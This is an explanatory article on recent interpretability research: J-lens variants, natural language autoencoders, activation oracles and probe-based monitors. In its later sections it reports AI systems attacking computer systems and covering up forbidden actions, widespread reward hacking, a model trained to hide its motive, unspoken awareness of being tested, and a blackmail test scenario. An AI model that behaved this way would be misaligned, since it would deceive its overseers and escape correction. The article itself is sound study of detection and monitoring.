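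Averaging the derivatives can also cancel out real effects. Suppose a small change along some direction raises the logit of "bank" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the J-lens misses the direction even though it changes the logit in every context. Computing a separate linear map for each input avoids this, and some versions of this method reproduce the model's output exactly. But each map describes only one input, so it can't give each token a fixed direction across prompts.

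Some positions also produce very noisy derivatives, which distort the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. It groups similar activations at each layer, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_g w_g\, J_{\ell,g}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor results. The J++ lens also filters out irrelevant tokens that keep appearing, and it adopts a change from the R-lens, a variant designed to make readings from early layers more faithful. The R-lens replaces ordinary derivatives with layerwise relevance propagation, a different set of rules for tracing an output back through the layers. According to Anthropic, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either of the others, but the short announcement gives no figures.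 If better lenses find such concepts below layer 38, the proposed start of the workspace will have to move to an earlier layer.

### The comparison with the brain

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, see close parallels in function between this workspace and the J-space. The J-space holds a limited amount of information, which the model can report and use for many purposes, while routine processing carries on without it.

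In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown "ignition", which they observe in the brain when information enters the workspace suddenly and in an all-or-nothing way. The experiment with mixed countries partly answers this objection. They also suggested tasks like the one in which the model had to avoid naming France.

Dehaene and Naccache list several differences between the brain's workspace and the J-space. They expect the brain's workspace to depend on dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same residual stream that carries everything else. People can usually hold only three or four items in working memory, and it is unclear whether Claude's limits are comparable. The brain also sustains a thought by passing signals in loops, while an ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token. Dehaene and Naccache think that a sequence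 of layers could partly serve the same function as these loops, and that a model can also build on the text it has already written. Looped models, which run the same layers several times, are closer to the brain in this respect.

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are unusually available for reporting and reasoning, and they find strong evidence for this. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. The strongest is that the stream connects separate specialised modules, as the original theory requires. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found such modules.

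These are all claims about how a model processes information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain about it. Butlin and colleagues would find the claim about a single stream more convincing with evidence of attention heads that copy most of the J-space accurately. They also want an explanation of how information enters the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues say they don't yet have.

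## 2025–2026: from explaining whole models to monitoring them

The J-lens appeared while two of the best-known interpretability teams were changing their aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that fully explaining a model was no longer its top priority, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Both now give priority to work that could soon make AI systems safer, such as detecting misbehaviour and finding its cause. Their tools include probes, which require little enough compute to run on every token, and newer methods that describe an activation in sentences.

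### Why the two teams changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, including in the team's own work. Sparse autoencoders still had large reconstruction errors, and models compensated for removed components in ways that made causal tests harder to interpret. Most methods also worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, large models using tools and writing long chains of reasoning. At the same time, newer models did things that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising when they were being tested, so researchers could study these problems directly.

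The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a measurable task on today's models, called a proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first. It adopted this approach partly because it had spent months improving the reconstruction scores of its sparse autoencoders without learning whether they were useful. According to Nanda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

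Proxy tasks can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test but still miss every lie by a model that plans its deception more carefully.

Anthropic's team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and its activations may contain evidence missing from its text.

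Another reason concerns the chain of thought that many models write before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity may be fragile. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can do more steps internally, someone who reads only its text will miss more of them, though neither result shows that a model is hiding anything.

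### The case for full explanations

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares this to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Such understanding would be most useful when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a well-behaved model might be scheming. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

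Gao thinks progress in this research is measurable. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and checks how much worse the model performs. Tigges and colleagues later did something similar for single neurons. Another test checks whether a circuit still explains the behaviour after strict interventions on everything outside it. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

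As evidence of progress, Gao points to OpenAI's work on sparse models, which have very few connections. The 26 heads in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit have 64 channels each, for a total of 1,664. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI trained these models from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao expects researchers could extend the technique to existing models. He also thinks that with a fully interpretable model the size of the first GPT, they would learn how to build a larger one.

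One reader objected that a person could never keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Even to answer a single question with certainty, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model, such as a backup head, invalidates the answer.

Another reader replied that pragmatic methods can achieve only so much. If developers find an internal sign of misbehaviour and train the model to show less of it, the model may learn to misbehave without showing the sign. A deeper explanation might let them correct the cause. This seems to me the best argument for the ambitious programme, though it depends on researchers finding such explanations in time.

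A similar dispute took place in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One critic argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories, so planning research around its expected impact may steer people away from the most important discoveries. Someone replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that comparing methods with simpler ones favors whichever performs best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

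Google DeepMind doesn't want ambitious work to stop. It disagrees with Gao mainly about how to judge that work, and would use results on practical tasks rather than the completeness of an explanation.

### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Lenses and autoencoders describe an activation as a list of tokens or features, and a person still has to work out how they fit together. Patchscopes, the 2024 method that Biran and colleagues used to identify bridge entities, instead produces a sentence by having the model continue a prompt that contains the activation.

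Ordinary models aren't trained to describe their own activations, so researchers began to fine-tune models for the task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works much better. One dataset, by Pan and colleagues, uses conversations in which an opening instruction determines what the assistant will do. For example, if the instruction asks for paradoxes about quantum mechanics, researchers can use it to write questions with known answers about a later activation.

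In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the term "activation oracles" for models that answer questions about activations. They showed that an oracle does better if it is first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the text that came before an activation.

Oracles need training examples with known answers, and nobody has these for a model's unspoken reasoning. The question can also suggest the answer. If someone asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can give a plausible reply without relying on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, gave a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

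### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoided the need for known answers by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation $h_\ell$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor turns $z$ back into a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between that vector and the original:

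$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\ell - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h_\ell)$$

The verbaliser (AV) and the reconstructor (AR) both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser's prompt contains a placeholder and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with a rescaled copy of the activation. The reconstructor keeps only the model's first $\ell$ layers. It processes the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

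To measure success, they use the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell \rVert^2\right]}$$

Always guessing the average activation would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

An untrained copy used as the verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with ordinary fine-tuning. They cut off a text at a random point, save the activation there, and have Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would probably be tracking. Training both models on these lists brings FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4.

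Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions:

1. Take a batch of activations, and have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each.
2. Rebuild a vector from every description and measure its squared distance from the original.
3. Make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to smaller distances.
4. Train the reconstructor on the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

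For example, suppose the activation is (0.8, 0.6) and two descriptions lead to (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6). The squared distances from the activation are 0.01 and 0.09, so the first description does better than their average of 0.05 and the second does worse. Training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. An extra penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting far from its starting point.

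The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The main objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could have developed a private code. Some early runs without the fine-tuning stage did produce garbled text while FVE rose. To check the final versions, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

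### What the descriptions revealed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it answered in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't change the language of the reply. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

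In another test, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active in the original problem.

Researchers can also steer the model by editing a description. They rebuild one vector from the original description and another from the edited one, then add the difference to the activation. When they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way, they succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were incoherent.

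A second experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't mention the desired output. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered at a single token of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

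### Choice of layer

An NLA covers only one layer, and the choice of layer can determine what its explanations reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer two-thirds of the way through each model for their general tests. To audit a model with a hidden motive, they used a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature related to the motive. Explanations from NLAs trained at the two-thirds point often mentioned the model's individual habits but not the motive behind them.

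The rhyme experiment also depended on the layer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planned word. Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description consistently produced "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because the plan matters most at a different layer. A description that leaves out a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

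### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. On a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims and found that broad themes were correct more often than names or quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as FVE improved.

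Readers can check an NLA's claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for its claims about what the model was planning. The verbaliser is also powerful enough to infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses, which they test with other methods.

The amount of computation required is another limit. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 2,000-token conversation would take about a million tokens. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after the initial fine-tuning.

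### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

For the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI responses, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this.

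In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI agents had to discover why the model behaved oddly. Agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them all.

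The verbaliser started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. A description that mentions the study could therefore come from the verbaliser's own memory rather than from the activation. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to expose the motive, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the NLA decoded the activation correctly.

The researchers also changed an earlier scoring rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but could favour the NLA. When agents could search only the documents from the first training stage, which included the fictional study, they did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

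### Probes as monitors

NLAs take too much compute to run on every token a model processes, but linear probes don't. A probe on a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions scores a token with 2,880 multiplications, using an activation the model has already computed. A second language model that checks the same text has to process it from the beginning, usually with billions of multiplications per token.

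A monitor then has to combine the token scores into one decision. Suppose a harmful transcript of 1,000 tokens has five neighbouring tokens that score 10, and a harmless one of the same length has a single stray token that scores 10. All other tokens score −1, and the alarm goes off when the combined score is above 1.

| Rule | Harmful transcript | Harmless transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.95, no alarm | −0.99, no alarm |
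| Highest single token | 10, alarm | 10, false alarm |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 4.5, alarm | 0.1, no alarm |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes a short burst of harmful text, especially in long transcripts. Using the highest score avoids this but produces more false alarms. If one harmless token in 1,000 scored too high, independently of the others, a harmless transcript of 1,000 tokens would set off the alarm 63% of the time. Averaging over a short window is a compromise, but it assumes the evidence comes in neighbouring tokens. A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token, much as an attention head does.

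How well a probe works on new kinds of input depends on what it learned. Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful requests also worked on new phrasings, but some truth probes failed on negated statements.

### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts on three benchmarks for AI agents. The examples range from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a memorised solution after instructions to solve the problem independently, so these figures include much more than breaking into systems or stealing answers.

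To find an internal sign of this behaviour, the researchers computed a difference in means, as Marks and Tegmark had for truth, using simple, artificial code examples. They then checked which passages from the internet most strongly activated the resulting direction. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

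The direction isn't specific to code. But these passages discuss cheating, and a model might also represent the concept while deciding not to cheat. The examples therefore support the label "cheating" better than they support the title's claim that models know when they are cheating.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that a language model missed when checking the written reasoning, and that they worked well beyond their training data. Catching those missed cases is a more useful result than the resemblance to internet text, because a monitor is worth adding only if it catches something the existing one doesn't. Developers could use the probes to decide when to pause a training run, or to find impossible tasks and faulty graders that encourage models to cheat.

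### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations as it ran. According to Google DeepMind, the rate rose to about 8%.

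Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering vector. The change in behaviour is good evidence that the model's awareness of the test had hidden some problems, but steering can have side effects. According to Google DeepMind, a central difficulty of such experiments is showing that a change comes from lower awareness of the test.

Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied cases where a model doesn't write down such a suspicion. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, it decided against blackmail and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

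To measure how common this was, they took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as aware if the description of at least one token referred to an evaluation. A language model did the grading and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

By this measure, awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In conversations with real users it was below 1%, according to Anthropic.

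The percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. If 1% of tokens showed awareness independently of one another, 39% of responses would count as aware with a sample of 50 tokens, but only 10% with a sample of 10. The sample can also miss a short passage. On the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the NLA's output than in the model's own text. The researchers use the percentages to compare tests, not as the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

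Nobody can directly check what Opus 4.6 believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to shift its beliefs by steering it towards or away from the idea of being tested while it worked on six evaluations. On all six, the NLA detected more awareness of being tested when they steered towards the idea and less when they steered away, including on evaluations where the model's text never mentioned a test.

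This check is not fully independent, because the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one that the NLA describes. The NLA may simply have described the vector they added. In data from an earlier audit, steering away from awareness also reduced how often the model wrote about being tested, on the three evaluations with enough awareness to measure. That result is stronger evidence because it shows an effect on the model's own text.

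The other intervention changed the prompts instead of the activations. Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about identifying a chemical compound into a casual request from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise. No one had added a vector for the NLA to detect, so this result supports the view that the descriptions reflect how the model responded to the prompt.
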